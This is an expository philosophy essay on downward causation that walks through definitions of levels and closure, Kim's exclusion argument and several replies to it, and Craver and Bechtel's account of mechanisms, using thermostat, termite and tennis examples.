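# Downward causation without causal closure of the higher level

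## What do "level", "constraint" and "causal closure" mean?

Downward causation is causation from a large-scale feature of a system to the system's smaller parts. Biologists and physicists often describe their findings this way, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether the description can be literally true.

Suppose a landlord sets the thermostat in a tenant's room to 20 degrees and locks the cover. On a cold evening the air falls to 18, the thermostat switches on the heater, and many air molecules move faster than they otherwise would have. Most people would say that the fall in temperature made the heater come on. They would probably add that the molecules sped up partly because the landlord chose 20 degrees as the set point (the value toward which a controller drives what it regulates). But the room's temperature today does not by itself determine its temperature tomorrow,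 which also depends on the weather, the fuel supply and whether the landlord comes back to turn the dial down. The set point determines even less, since it has no effect when the heater is broken.

Can variables like these cause what molecules do, when neither determines what happens next without input from elsewhere? Or must a cause belong to a level that runs by itself? The answer depends a good deal on what "level", "cause" and "runs by itself" mean, and people writing on the subject have used each in several senses.

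### Levels

The most familiar levels are those of part and whole. Protons, neutrons and electrons make up atoms, atoms make up molecules, and molecules make up cells. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt defined levels in 1994 as divisions of stuff in which "wholes at one level function as parts at the next". Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, sets this beside a definition from the biologist Stanley Salthe, who wrote in 1985 that "higher levels regulate lower ones and lower ones give rise to higher ones". Salthe's definition has the awkward consequence that anyone who accepts that there are levels has already accepted something very like downward causation, because it includes regulation by higher levels. Wimsatt's definition leaves open whether higher levels affect lower ones.

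The philosopher of science Jim Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, describes another way to sort things into levels, based on which details can be ignored. A chemist who wants to know how atoms combine can ignore nearly everything about the strong and weak forces inside the nucleus. Those forces do matter, because if they were sufficiently different there would be no stable atoms. But they affect chemistry only through a few quantities, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, and once those are fixed, the remaining detail makes no difference.

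Suppose that changing either a large set of detailed variables L or a small set of coarse variables U from outside can change an effect E. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if, when U is held at some value, E stays the same however L varies in ways compatible with that value. For a gas, L has more than 10<sup>24</sup> dimensions, six for the position and momentum of each molecule, while U is a handful of thermodynamic quantities and E can be the pressure. The condition fails for a vanishingly small set of odd molecular arrangements. Whether L is conditionally irrelevant also depends on the choice of E. Explaining the specific heat of the gas instead of its pressure requires quantum mechanics, and the coarse variables are no longer enough.

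Woodward's remaining notion of level concerns what people can calculate. Neuroscientists have models that divide one neuron into as many as 1,000 compartments, and these account well for the behaviour of the cell's branches. Nobody can combine them into a workable model of the whole neuron, so researchers model the overall shape of its electrical pulse with a single compartment, which leaves out the neuron's spatial structure. Levels in this sense depend partly on human limits, but the simpler model succeeds because of conditional irrelevance, which is a fact about nature.

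These ways of sorting often agree, but they don't have to. Nucleons and electrons are both parts of molecules. Chemists can ignore the details of the forces between nucleons but not the electromagnetic behaviour of electrons, so knowing that something is a part tells us very little about whether it can be ignored. Size is no better a guide, since viruses and bacteria have helped to defeat armies despite being tiny.

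Some philosophers conclude that we should drop the word "level". Markus Eronen proposed in 2013 that we talk only of composition and scale, and argued that apparent cases of downward causation can then be analysed away. Umerez finds the complaint about vagueness overstated. Mario Bunge made the same complaint in 1960, and ecologists and evolutionary biologists have since developed detailed theories of hierarchy that the critics seldom cite. Eronen's criticism does apply to anyone who switches between senses of "level" mid-argument. But changing the vocabulary doesn't remove the phenomenon, because the landlord's dial alters the motion of the molecules whether or not anyone says it is at a higher level.

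A level is a group of variables that people use together to describe a system at one grain or scale. This loose definition is enough for most purposes, but when the variables are sorted into levels by part and whole, it helps to say so.

### Variables, realisers and interventions

A higher-level variable is a quantity determined by the joint state of many components, such as the temperature of the air or the voltage across a cell's membrane. Neither is defined for a single component, since one molecule has a speed but no temperature. Many different molecular arrangements give the air a temperature of 20 degrees, and each is called a realiser of that temperature.

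The room cannot get warmer while every molecule goes on exactly as before. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that the higher-level state cannot change unless the lower-level state changes too. El-Hani and Queiroz (2005), in *Downward Determination*, call nearly the same idea "synchronic determination". "Synchronic" means that the molecules' motion and the temperature occur at the same time, so supervenience is not itself a case of causation. Tabaczek, in *The Metaphysics of Downward Causation*, reports the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's distinction between two ideas that people include in the term. Covariation means that the higher level never differs unless the lower level does, and dependence means that the lower-level state makes the higher-level state what it is. Supervenience is weaker than it looks because covariation alone does not establish dependence.

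Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions. An intervention sets one variable from outside and affects others only through it. In Woodward's example, researchers move a low-ranking monkey to a less competitive troop, where his rank rises. If his serotonin then changes, that is evidence that rank affects brain chemistry. The researchers would have to check that the upheaval of the move did not cause the change. Otherwise, the move would not count as an intervention on rank. In general, X causes Y if some intervention on X regularly changes Y, or changes the probabilities of Y's values. When X is a higher-level variable and Y a lower-level one, this is downward causation. The cosmologist George Ellis, whom Woodward quotes, uses almost the same test.

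"Regularly" is a strong condition. Setting a temperature to 19 degrees means putting the air into one of the many arrangements that realise 19 degrees, and nobody controls which. For the temperature to count as the cause, all or nearly all of those arrangements must have the same effect. A room's average temperature is therefore a poor candidate for what switches on a heater, because the thermostat measures only the air next to its sensor. If the room averages 19 degrees, the heater comes on when the air is evenly mixed but stays off when the air is warm near the sensor and cold by the window. The temperature at the sensor is a good candidate, even though it is also an average over an enormous number of molecules.

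Woodward adds that cause and effect must be distinct. He spells this out as independent fixability, meaning that it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have. This requirement matters most when one variable describes a whole and the other describes a part of it.

A constraint is something that limits or channels a process while staying nearly unchanged over the time the process takes. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of a gas in an insulated cylinder with a piston. A stationary piston limits where the molecules can go, and they do not noticeably alter it. If someone slowly pushes the piston in, the average kinetic energy of the molecules rises. That push is an intervention on the volume, and it passes the test for downward causation. It is much less obvious whether the piston was causing anything while it was stationary.

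### Termite jaws and a rolling wheel

Ideas of this kind are older than the phrase "downward causation". In 1923 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that physical events in a living thing run differently than they would have without life. Sources disagree about where the phrase came from. Hodgson's *Downward Causation* traces it to the neurobiologist Roger Sperry in the 1960s, while El-Hani and Queiroz credit the psychologist Donald Campbell, who used it in the title of a 1974 paper. The passages from 1964 that Sperry later reprinted contain the idea but not the phrase.

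Campbell's example, retold by the educational website Counterbalance, was the jaws of worker termites and ants, which are about as well suited to their work as an engineer could make them. The lower-level explanation, that genes specify proteins and proteins make up the jaw, is sound, but it leaves out why this termite has this DNA rather than one of the countless other possible sequences. Explaining that requires selection. Termites with worse jaws left fewer descendants, so the success or failure of whole animals determined which molecules are now common. In Campbell's words, quoted by Tabaczek, the laws of the selective system above "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances".

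Selection affects which variants survive over many generations. It exerts no force on molecules, and the chemical reactions in a termite still follow the ordinary laws of chemistry. Campbell summed up the principle by saying that lower-level processes "are restrained by and act in conformity to the laws of the higher level" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation*). "Restrained" suggests a constraint, and the termite example is easy to read that way. On this reading, the lower-level laws allow many outcomes, and selection narrows them down.

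In *Mind-Brain Interaction*, Sperry (1980) describes a wheel rolling downhill as carrying its atoms along a path that depends on the properties of the whole wheel, regardless of what the atoms would have done by themselves. Sperry had used the wheel as a model of the mind since 1969. On this view, a train of thought governs when and where nerve cells fire, much as the rolling governs where the atoms go. Sperry said that this breaks no lower-level law and that mental properties do not intervene in the physiology of the brain, a condition Hodgson calls "Sperry's Rule".

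In a passage in *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, the philosopher John Heil grants that one can explain the particles' motion by saying that the wheel rolled, but he takes "the wheel" to be shorthand for a great many interacting particles. On his view, the example shows downward explanation but not downward causation. This objection is stronger against the wheel than against the termite. The wheel's rolling at a given moment includes the motion of its atoms at that moment, so it is hard to see how one could cause the other. In the termite case, a selective death in one generation is plainly distinct from the frequency of a gene in the next.

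In *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation* (2000), Claus Emmeche, Simo Køppe and Frederik Stjernfelt distinguish strong, medium and weak versions. In the strong version, something at a higher level changes the laws that hold below. They reject this as contrary to science, and hardly anyone in the debate defends it. Sperry's Rule excludes it too, although Sperry's talk of atoms "overpowered" by the whole can sound like it. In the medium version, higher-level entities are constraining conditions for what happens below, as when a thought limits which states the brain goes into. In the weak version, the higher level is only a form or pattern of organisation, such as an attractor, a region of possible states that a system enters and does not leave. They think the weak version is physically acceptable but may not be a workable description of how a mind relates to a brain or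 a cell to its molecules.

### Four kinds of closure

Much of the disagreement is about closure, a word with four meanings in this literature. The causal closure of physics is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Kim, quoted in Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), writes that anyone tracing the causes of a physical event "need never go outside the physical domain". Closure of a level means that the level's variables fix their own later values, or the probabilities of those values, without input from other levels. Closure of a set of levels means that several levels meet this condition together, though none meets it alone. Closure of constraints, an idea from theoretical biology, means that each constraint in a system helps to maintain others and needs others to maintain it.

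A system can have one of these kinds of closure without the others. In the landlord's room, physics may be closed, as far as anyone knows, but the temperature certainly is not. Adding the set point, the state of the heater and the weather gives a set of variables that is much closer to being closed. Adding variables would not give the room closure of constraints, because nothing in the room repairs the heater or rebuilds the walls. A living cell is a better candidate, because its membrane keeps in the enzymes that help to make the membrane. The cell can have closure of constraints even while food and heat pass through it. Kim's argument that physical causes make higher-level causes redundant relies on the closure of physics, and closure of constraints does not answer that argument merely because it shares the name.

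The thermostat casts doubt on the closure of a single level. McKenzie writes that a stratum (McKenzie's word for a level) is well defined if there is closure. But a level can fail to be closed in two ways, which have quite different consequences.

One way a level can fail to be causally closed is that its future may depend on lower-level detail. For example, a room's average temperature doesn't determine what the heater does next, because that depends on where in the room the warm air is. Two rooms with the same average can therefore develop differently, and no further information at the level of averages is enough to predict how.

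The other way closure can fail is that the level's future may depend on inputs, either from the environment or from a level above. The temperature at the sensor can be a good summary of the molecules around it, but its later values still depend on whether a cold front arrives or the landlord turns the dial. Living things depend on such inputs throughout. The philosopher Richard Campbell (not the Campbell of the termite example) stresses that organisms are far from equilibrium and persist only by exchange with their surroundings.

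If a variable's effects depend on lower-level detail, setting it to one value can have different effects depending on how that value is realised, which casts doubt on whether the variable is a cause at all. Dependence on inputs does not raise this doubt. For a given set point and heater, a sensor reading of 18 degrees has the same effect however the molecules realise it. Showing only that a level is "not closed" therefore does not establish anything about whether its variables are causes, because closure can fail through either kind of dependence.

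A level may fail in both ways at once. Woodward cites a model of major depression in men by Kenneth Kendler and colleagues, which includes genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent. None of these makes the others irrelevant. Relative to the personality variables, genetic risk is an influence from a lower level and the loss of a parent is an influence from outside. Woodward borrows the term "causal leakage" for cases like this, and warns that heuristics built on a sharp separation of levels can mislead there. The Navier–Stokes equations are at the other extreme. They account for much of the behaviour of fluids without any information about molecules, although anyone using them must still specify what is stirring the fluid.

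One side of the argument starts from the intuition that a cause must belong to a self-sufficient level. If the temperature in the next hour depends on the weather and the landlord as well as on the temperature now, it seems generous to credit the temperature, or its level, with causal powers of its own. The philosopher Simone Gozzano finds a related tension within downward causation. It presupposes distinct levels, and those who believe in emergence want the levels to be autonomous, but the more the levels act on one another, the less distinct they look.

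According to the other intuition, a cause needs only a reliable effect. Woodward's and Ellis's tests both apply this standard, and neither requires a cause to be able to determine its own future. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 23 and the heater works, the molecules speed up, regardless of what the landlord does with the dial next week.

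## If physics is causally closed, can anything at a higher level be a cause?

Suppose the landlord decides to turn the heating up and reaches for the dial. A physiologist could trace the arm's movement back through the muscles and motor neurons to activity in the brain, and would expect each nerve cell's firing to have a physical cause. The brain activity seems to be enough to move the arm, so it is hard to see what the decision contributes.

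Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Kim's target was nonreductive physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, although minds and other higher-level things are not identical to anything physical. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, reconstruct the version in Kim's 2005 book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*. Slightly simplified and applied to the landlord, its premises are:

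1. **Supervenience.** The landlord could not have decided differently without some physical difference, most obviously in the landlord's brain.
2. **Distinctness.** The decision is not identical to the brain activity that realises it.
3. **Causal closure of physics.** If the arm's movement has a cause at the moment of the decision, it has a sufficient physical cause at that moment.
4. **Exclusion.** An event cannot have two distinct sufficient causes at the same moment, except in a genuine case of overdetermination.
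5. **No systematic overdetermination.** Decisions and brain activity do not routinely overdetermine the movements of arms.

A death is overdetermined when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. A decision and the brain activity that realises it differ from the two shots, because brain activity of exactly that sort could not have occurred without the decision.

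By closure, the arm's movement has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain activity. The decision is distinct from that activity, and the two do not overdetermine the movement. So, by exclusion, the decision did not cause the movement.

Kim uses supervenience to argue that one mental state can cause another only through downward causation. Suppose a decision makes the landlord feel generous. The feeling must also have a physical realiser, and on Kim's view the only way to produce the feeling is to produce a realiser of it. Causation within the higher level therefore requires downward causation, so if decisions can't move arms because downward causation is impossible, they can't cause other mental states either. If this reasoning works, it applies beyond minds and also rules out the temperature at a thermostat's sensor as a cause.

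Kim took it for granted that decisions move arms, and concluded that distinctness is false. On this view, the decision is the physical cause under another description.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show that one of Kim's two versions of his argument does not depend on closure. The brain activity guarantees the decision, so Kim reasons that if the decision is enough to move the arm, the brain activity must be enough too. The movement then has a sufficient physical cause, whether or not physics as a whole is closed. Anyone who accepts supervenience and this reasoning therefore cannot avoid the argument just by denying closure.

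Marras and Yli-Vakkuri also find a gap between distinctness and exclusion. Nonreductive physicalists say that deciding to turn up the heating is not the same *property* as any property of neurons, since different brains could realise the same decision in different ways. But exclusion is about particular events, so Kim has to assume, roughly, that instances of different properties are always different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that this begs the question. Someone can consistently hold that deciding is not a type of neural activity, but that a particular decision one evening was a particular burst of neural activity. Then there is only one event, so there is no second cause to exclude.

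### Do two sufficient causes have to compete?

The most common replies accept supervenience and closure but reject exclusion. Kim once called exclusion "virtually an analytic truth", meaning roughly that it is true by definition. Morris (2023), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism*, doubts this and cites a counterexample from Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane. When a hammer resting on soft clay leaves a dent, the hammer and its head both cause the dent, but they aren't separate causes in the way that two shots from a firing squad are.

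Karen Bennett, whom Morris also discusses, argues that a decision and the brain activity that realises it need not compete, because they are closely connected. If the brain activity brings the decision with it, finding both is not a coincidence, as it would be if two bullets arrived at once. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, describe a similar pattern in explanations. Lightning and a discarded match are rival explanations of how a bushfire started, but lightning and climate change are not.

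Kim had a better defence of exclusion than the appeal to definition. Perhaps real causes *produce* their effects, and only the brain activity produces the arm's movement. The decision might then be a cause only in the weaker sense that the arm would have stayed still without it. Exclusion is more plausible for production, because if the neurons fully produce the movement, there is nothing left for the decision to produce. But the philosopher Barry Loewer has questioned whether physics contains production in this sense. If it doesn't, requiring causes to produce their effects would rule out physical causes as well as mental ones.

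Morris thinks that the exclusion argument should rest on simplicity alone. If the brain activity accounts for the movement, a theory that adds a distinct decision has one more cause than it needs. This argument is more modest, as Morris acknowledges, because a hypothesis can be needlessly complicated without being impossible. It seems strong against a decision postulated in addition to the brain activity, as a soul might be. It is weaker against a decision that the brain activity guarantees, because no longer counting that decision as a cause would not remove anything from the world.

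### Causes as difference-makers

Jim Woodward, Christian List and Peter Menzies treat exclusion more systematically, starting from the idea that causes make a difference to their effects. Under List and Menzies' definition in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if, in relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present and absent whenever F is absent.

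Their example is a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, since a patient on 100 mg stays ill. Taking exactly 150 mg was sufficient for the cure, but it did not make the difference, because the patient would also have recovered on 200 mg. So a sufficient condition can be too specific to count as the cause.

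List and Menzies apply this to experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded from neurons in a region of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The recordings were of average firing rates, and many different sequences of individual spikes give the same average. Suppose one particular sequence realises a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit. If that sequence had not occurred, the monkey might well have had the same intention with slightly different spikes, and reached for the fruit anyway. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact sequence fails one of them.

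In a case like this, the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of Kim's exclusion, because the effect doesn't depend on how the intention is realised. But if slightly different spikes would have spoiled the reach, both the intention and the exact sequence of spikes can make a difference, and exclusion is false. List and Menzies conclude that whether exclusion holds depends on the particular system and can't be worked out from the meaning of "cause".

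The monkey experiment illustrates that a coarse variable can be a better candidate for the cause than a fine-grained one, which is enough for downward causation from a higher-level variable. But an average firing rate is itself a property of neurons, so the recordings cannot show that an intention does anything that a coarse description of the brain leaves out. The claim that the mind is more than a pattern of brain activity needs a further argument.

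Kim's premises are also ambiguous between "cause" as a sufficient condition and "cause" as a difference-maker. If a cause is a sufficient condition, closure is plausible, but the drug example shows that a sufficient condition need not compete with a difference-maker. If a cause is a difference-maker, closure is doubtful, because the exact pattern of spikes may be sufficient for the effect without making the difference to it. Kim's argument works only if all its premises are true on the same meaning of "cause".

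Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to the account and questions whether exclusion is false for difference-makers. Kim thought that replies of this general kind call decisions "causes" without justification, since the basic physical properties still do all the causing.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for when testing for causes. One such assumption is that we could test whether the decision matters by holding the brain activity fixed, changing the decision and watching the arm. Supervenience makes this test impossible even in principle, so it cannot show that the decision has no effect. According to *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (2024), Woodward thinks that Kim's argument cannot be stated coherently in terms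 of interventions. Critics object that every intervention on the decision also changes the brain. Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, answers that this is harmless when the variables stand in a non-causal relation like supervenience.

### The angle between two forces

David Yates now agrees with Kim about the free lunch, and looks for higher-level causes inside physics instead. His *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation* (2024) starts with two electric charges and a point X some distance from both. Suppose each charge alone would produce a field of strength 1 at X. The total field strength is 2 if the two fields point the same way, about 1.4 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

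If one charge moves in a circle around X, its distance from X stays the same, and so does the strength of its own field there, but the total field changes because the angle between the fields changes. The angle is a higher-level property in Yates's sense, meaning a property that things have in virtue of other properties. The charges form this angle in virtue of their distances from each other and from X, and many different sets of distances would give the same angle.

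Yates uses the example to test how strong a closure principle has to be before it threatens higher-level causes. Kim's closure premise is only that the effect has a sufficient physical cause. A stronger principle adds that the basic physical properties of that cause, such as charge and distance, supply all the powers that the effect requires. Yates is willing to accept this too, but it rules out a role for higher-level properties only if supplying powers is the only way a property can contribute causally, which he denies. An angle has no power of its own, since uncharged beads in the same arrangement would produce no field. But it affects what the powers of the charges do, much as a knife's power to cut butter takes effect only when the knife touches the butter in the right way.

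So Yates accepts a very strong form of closure but denies that it leaves higher-level properties without a causal role. The example also bears on whether higher-level causation requires a self-sufficient level. On Yates's account, the angle contributes to the effect even though it does not determine the field without the charges and distances.

There is a fairly simple objection to the example. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the charges from X, and d is the distance between them, school trigonometry gives the angle θ:

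cos θ = (r₁² + r₂² − d²) / 2r₁r₂

A physicist can therefore calculate the total field from charges and distances without mentioning an angle. Yates would answer that this combination of distances matters only because it fixes the angle. The effect of changing d depends on r₁ and r₂ staying the same, and all three are needed to determine which way the fields point. That is a reasonable point about explanation, but it does not obviously show that the angle is an extra cause.

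According to a related objection, the charges and distances explain why a particle accelerates, while geometry explains why *that* explanation works. Yates admits to having no refutation, but finds it odd that geometry should be needed to predict the motion and yet not help explain it. The formula above weakens this reply, because the prediction needs only a function of the distances.

Even if Yates is right about angles, much more would be needed to show that the landlord's decision is a cause. The account suits chemistry best, because chemists classify molecules by shape, for example as bent or linear. Yates thinks something similar may hold in neuroscience but grants that the simple account may not extend there naturally.

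### Are the premises more than maxims?

John Norton objects that nobody has given adequate evidence for closure or exclusion. In *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Norton (2022) compares them to a long line of confident principles about causes that science later discarded. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet for two centuries, in the best theory of gravity, bodies did exactly that. Many nineteenth-century thinkers equated causation with determinism, a view science dropped after quantum mechanics arrived. Norton thinks Kim relies on principles of the same kind, without defining "cause" or drawing anything of substance from psychology or neuroscience.

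Norton's own example of downward causation is a dish of water. Warm water evaporates faster than cold, and you can warm it by moving it to a warmer room, putting it on a hot plate or leaving it in the sun. Each raises the water's temperature and therefore the probability that a given molecule will escape. If a molecule of mass m escapes when its upward speed exceeds V, that probability is roughly proportional to exp(−mV²/2kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. So the logarithm of the evaporation rate should equal a constant minus another constant divided by T. You can derive the same relation from thermodynamics without referring to molecules.

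The hot plate and the sun heat the water through different molecular events, but both raise the temperature T. Even if the real causes were all molecular, as a critic can reply, temperature is the useful thing to know about for anyone who wants the water gone.

Norton adds that Kim's own rules may permit this case. In a 1989 paper, Kim applied exclusion only where two causes are distinct and each is sufficient. Transferring heat to the water and energising its molecules are the same process under two descriptions, so neither excludes the other. This reply denies that the two causes are distinct, just as Kim did for decisions. It keeps the temperature as a cause, but only by treating temperature as nothing more than a fact about molecules.

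Norton cites the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who thinks that quantum physics shows closure to be false. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat dies if a radioactive atom happens to decay. The death has a cause, but nothing beforehand was sufficient for it. Yates avoids this problem by counting a cause as sufficient if it fixes the chances of its effect, although Lowe argues that switching to probabilities does not rescue closure. In any case, a chance event in one of the landlord's neurons would only make the arm's movement less predictable, without making the decision one of its causes.

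Norton's criticism is more damaging to exclusion than to closure. Physiologists have looked for the physical causes of muscle contractions and found them, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show that an event cannot have causes at two different levels. Norton still does not conclude that downward causation is a deep fact about the world, because whether it occurs depends on which definition of causation one adopts. People who disagree about it often agree on every fact about the case.

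### Particles that need no instructions

The physicist Sean Carroll has a version of the exclusion argument that avoids most of this dispute about the word "cause". In a blog post on downward causation, he points out that a description of the world in terms of atoms and forces has as many equations as unknowns, so any question asked in those terms has an answer in those terms. If a higher-level process independently affected where the atoms go, there would be more equations than unknowns, and in general no solution would satisfy them all.

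The sceptics' best case, applied to the landlord, is that a calculator could work out the path of the arm without ever using the concept of a decision, given the laws of physics and the state of every particle in the landlord's body and surroundings. The particles follow their own laws, so nothing at a higher level is needed to direct them.

This rules out a decision that acts as an additional force, but not one that supervenes on the particles. Defining a gas's temperature as a function of its molecules' motion adds one unknown and one equation, so the equations still have a solution. The same is true of the landlord's decision if the state of the particles fixes it. The calculator has no separate term for the decision, but its starting information includes everything the decision consists of.

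Carroll would not object to much of this. Carroll thinks temperature, baseball and free will are real because they are useful ways to organise the large-scale world, and that mental states can be causes within a vocabulary of minds and reasons. In this view, problems arise only when people mix vocabularies, such as by asking how feelings affect protons. Carroll's test for a good vocabulary is whether people can use it to describe how things develop without borrowing terms from another level. If they can't, Carroll says they should add terms until they can.

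That test comes close to requiring that a level be closed, and the thermostat shows why it may be too strict. A good description of the room has to include the set point, so anyone explaining why certain molecules near the heater sped up will mention the set point and molecules in the same sentence. That sentence has a testable meaning, since turning the dial would change the molecules' speeds. The warning against mixing vocabularies is good advice when nobody can say how a feeling relates to a proton, but it seems less compelling when we know the whole chain from the dial to the heater to the air.

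John Heil would treat sentences like the one about the rolling wheel as explanations that report no downward causation. In the same passage of *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, he adds that molecules do behave in new ways when they belong to a collection, because they interact so extensively and can change one another. He attributes the powers involved to the individual molecules.

Heil is right that a good explanation can mention a whole without adding a new force to its parts. But separating explanation from causation in this way depends on treating causes as things that produce their effects. For Woodward, the decision is a cause if changing it would reliably change the path of the arm, and nothing further has to pass between them. Heil and Woodward could agree about every particle in the landlord's body and still disagree about whether the decision is a cause, which is some evidence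 for Norton's diagnosis.

### Closed physics without a closed level

Whether the causal closure of physics rules out higher-level causes depends largely on what counts as physical. Tiehen, in *Grounding Causal Closure*, observes that true closure principles are easy to construct. Since there are no unicorns, every non-unicorn event that has a cause has a non-unicorn cause. This principle doesn't stop decisions from being causes, because decisions are themselves non-unicorn events. Similarly, if "physical" covers everything made up entirely of physical parts, the landlord's decision may itself be the physical cause that closure requires. Closure threatens the decision's status as a cause only if "physical" means something narrower, such as the states of neurons or particles.

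In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), the University of Tokyo engineers Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, writing with Carr, say that Kim's argument is invalid because it conflates the closure of physics with closure within a level, a criticism they credit to Mayr. The distinction is a good one. The present state of the air molecules in the tenant's room does not fix their state ten minutes from now, because that also depends on where the landlord has set the dial, so the level of air molecules is not closed. Physics may still be closed, since the dial is a physical object and acts on the air through wires and a heater.

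A description of neural firing alone in the landlord's brain is not closed either, because what the neurons do next also depends on signals from the eyes, hormones and blood supply. George Ellis goes further and claims that the lowest level is incomplete without its context. But the weaker point is enough to show that physics can be closed while no single level of description is. It defeats any version of the exclusion argument that assumes neurons or air molecules determine their own future.

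Kim can restate the argument without that assumption by starting from the *total* physical state, including the air, dial, heater, landlord and everything else that could affect the room in the next ten minutes. If physics is closed, that state is sufficient for what the air molecules do. The set point supervenes on that state but is not identical to it, so given the exclusion principle, the set point causes nothing.

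It is also doubtful that Kim made the mistake, since the closure premise requires a physical cause without specifying its level. In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) themselves read Kim as claiming that earlier physical states of the world fix later ones, which is a claim about the total state. They now object instead that Kim equates closure with determinism. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without identifying any of them as the cause. People change accelerations by applying forces and generally cannot do the reverse, but that asymmetry is not in the equation. So a total state that determines the future is not automatically a cause of it. This might block the restated argument, but only for someone who defines causes by what can be manipulated, and such a person already has Woodward's reasons for rejecting exclusion.

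A short proof by Ohmura and colleagues brings their position closer to Kim's than their criticism of him suggests. Let *x* be the lower-level state and *X* a higher-level variable that depends on it, so that *X* = *b*(*x*). Suppose the next lower-level state is *p*(*x*, *X*). Substituting gives *p*(*x*, *b*(*x*)), which depends on *x* alone. They infer that *X* has no causal power. So in their Dual-Laws Model, the higher-level cause is a sequence of symbols that does not depend on *x*. But if a machine stores the sequence anywhere, the sequence is part of the machine's total physical state, and one can repeat the substitution with that state in place of *x*.

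However, the substitution does not show that *X* lacks causal power. If a switch determines whether there is a spark, and the spark determines whether some gas ignites, we can write the ignition as a function of the switch alone, but the spark still ignites the gas. The cases differ in that the spark comes after the switch, whereas *X* occurs at the same time as *x*, but the example shows that a variable can be left out of an equation even when it is a cause.

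The restated argument is also a problem for Kim. In List and Menzies's formulation of exclusion, if one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it is a cause. The firing of the landlord's motor neurons is distinct from the total physical state and supervenes on it, since the firing cannot change unless that state changes. So exclusion would rule out the motor neurons as a cause of the arm's movement, along with everything else short of the total state. Kim could exempt them because they are *part* of the sufficient cause, as the head is part of the hammer that dents the clay. Someone who holds that the landlord's decision is a cause will then ask for the same exemption, and Kim would need a reason other than closure to refuse it.

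The causal closure of physics implies very little about whether higher levels are closed. In a world where physics is closed, a higher level can come close to fixing its own future, as the flow of a fluid does, or fall far short, as a room's temperature does. Given supervenience, the closure of physics implies only that when a higher level fails to fix its own future, there is no need to look beyond the physical for what is missing. Kim's argument doesn't support the idea that only a self-sufficient level can contain causes, because none of its premises concerns whether the higher level is closed. If the argument succeeds, it rules out the pressure of a fluid as a cause just as it rules out the landlord's set point.

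## Can a property of a whole change one of its parts?

A nerve cell's membrane is full of channels, which are proteins with a pore that lets particular ions (charged atoms) through. Physiologists say the voltage across the membrane opens and shuts these channels. The channels are parts of the membrane, so the membrane can seem to be acting on itself.

Since Hume, most philosophers have assumed that a cause must be wholly distinct from its effect, and a whole is not wholly distinct from its parts. This worry arises whether or not physics is closed. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel 2007) quotes David Lewis's requirement that the two events neither overlap nor imply each other. Speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaking of its first half, and speaking doesn't cause speaking loudly. If membranes and channels are related in the same way, the physiologists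 are describing something other than causation.

### Hal plays tennis

Craver and Bechtel object only to causation between a mechanism (a set of parts organised so that together they do something) and one of its own components. They assume that an organised whole can have effects that none of its parts could have alone. They also see no problem with causation between things of very different sizes. A virus can kill a general, and this isn't puzzling, because the virus is not a component of the general.

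One reason people doubt that a whole can change its own parts is that many think of causation as a transfer of something, such as energy or charge, from one thing to another. If a part of a cell has a certain charge, the cell already has that charge by having the part, so there is nothing to transfer. Timing is another difficulty. If the whole is in some state only because of what a part is doing, and the part is doing it at that same moment only because of the state of the whole, neither can start without the other.

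Allowing the influence time to travel removes that circle, but Craver and Bechtel also point to an asymmetry. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but lengthening a shadow doesn't move the sun. In a mechanism, however, damaging a component changes how the whole behaves, and making the whole behave differently also changes the component. They take this as a sign of constitution, meaning that the organised activity of the parts makes up the activity of the whole.

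People easily confuse constitution with causation. The philosopher Patricia Churchland found an example in a Betty Crocker cookbook. The book correctly explains that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but wrongly adds that the molecules then produce heat by rubbing together. The heat is the motion of the molecules, so the motion does not have to produce it.

Craver and Bechtel's main example of apparent downward causation is a man called Hal who walks onto a tennis court and serves. Soon his muscle cells are taking up more glucose from the blood because Hal started to play tennis, which is something the whole man does. Craver and Bechtel accept this explanation and then break it down into steps. Nerve signals make the muscles contract, and the contractions use up ATP, the molecule that supplies the energy, and turn it into ADP. The extra ADP can then accept phosphate at the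 end of the chain of reactions that breaks down glucose. This lets the earlier reactions in the chain go ahead, so the cell processes more glucose.

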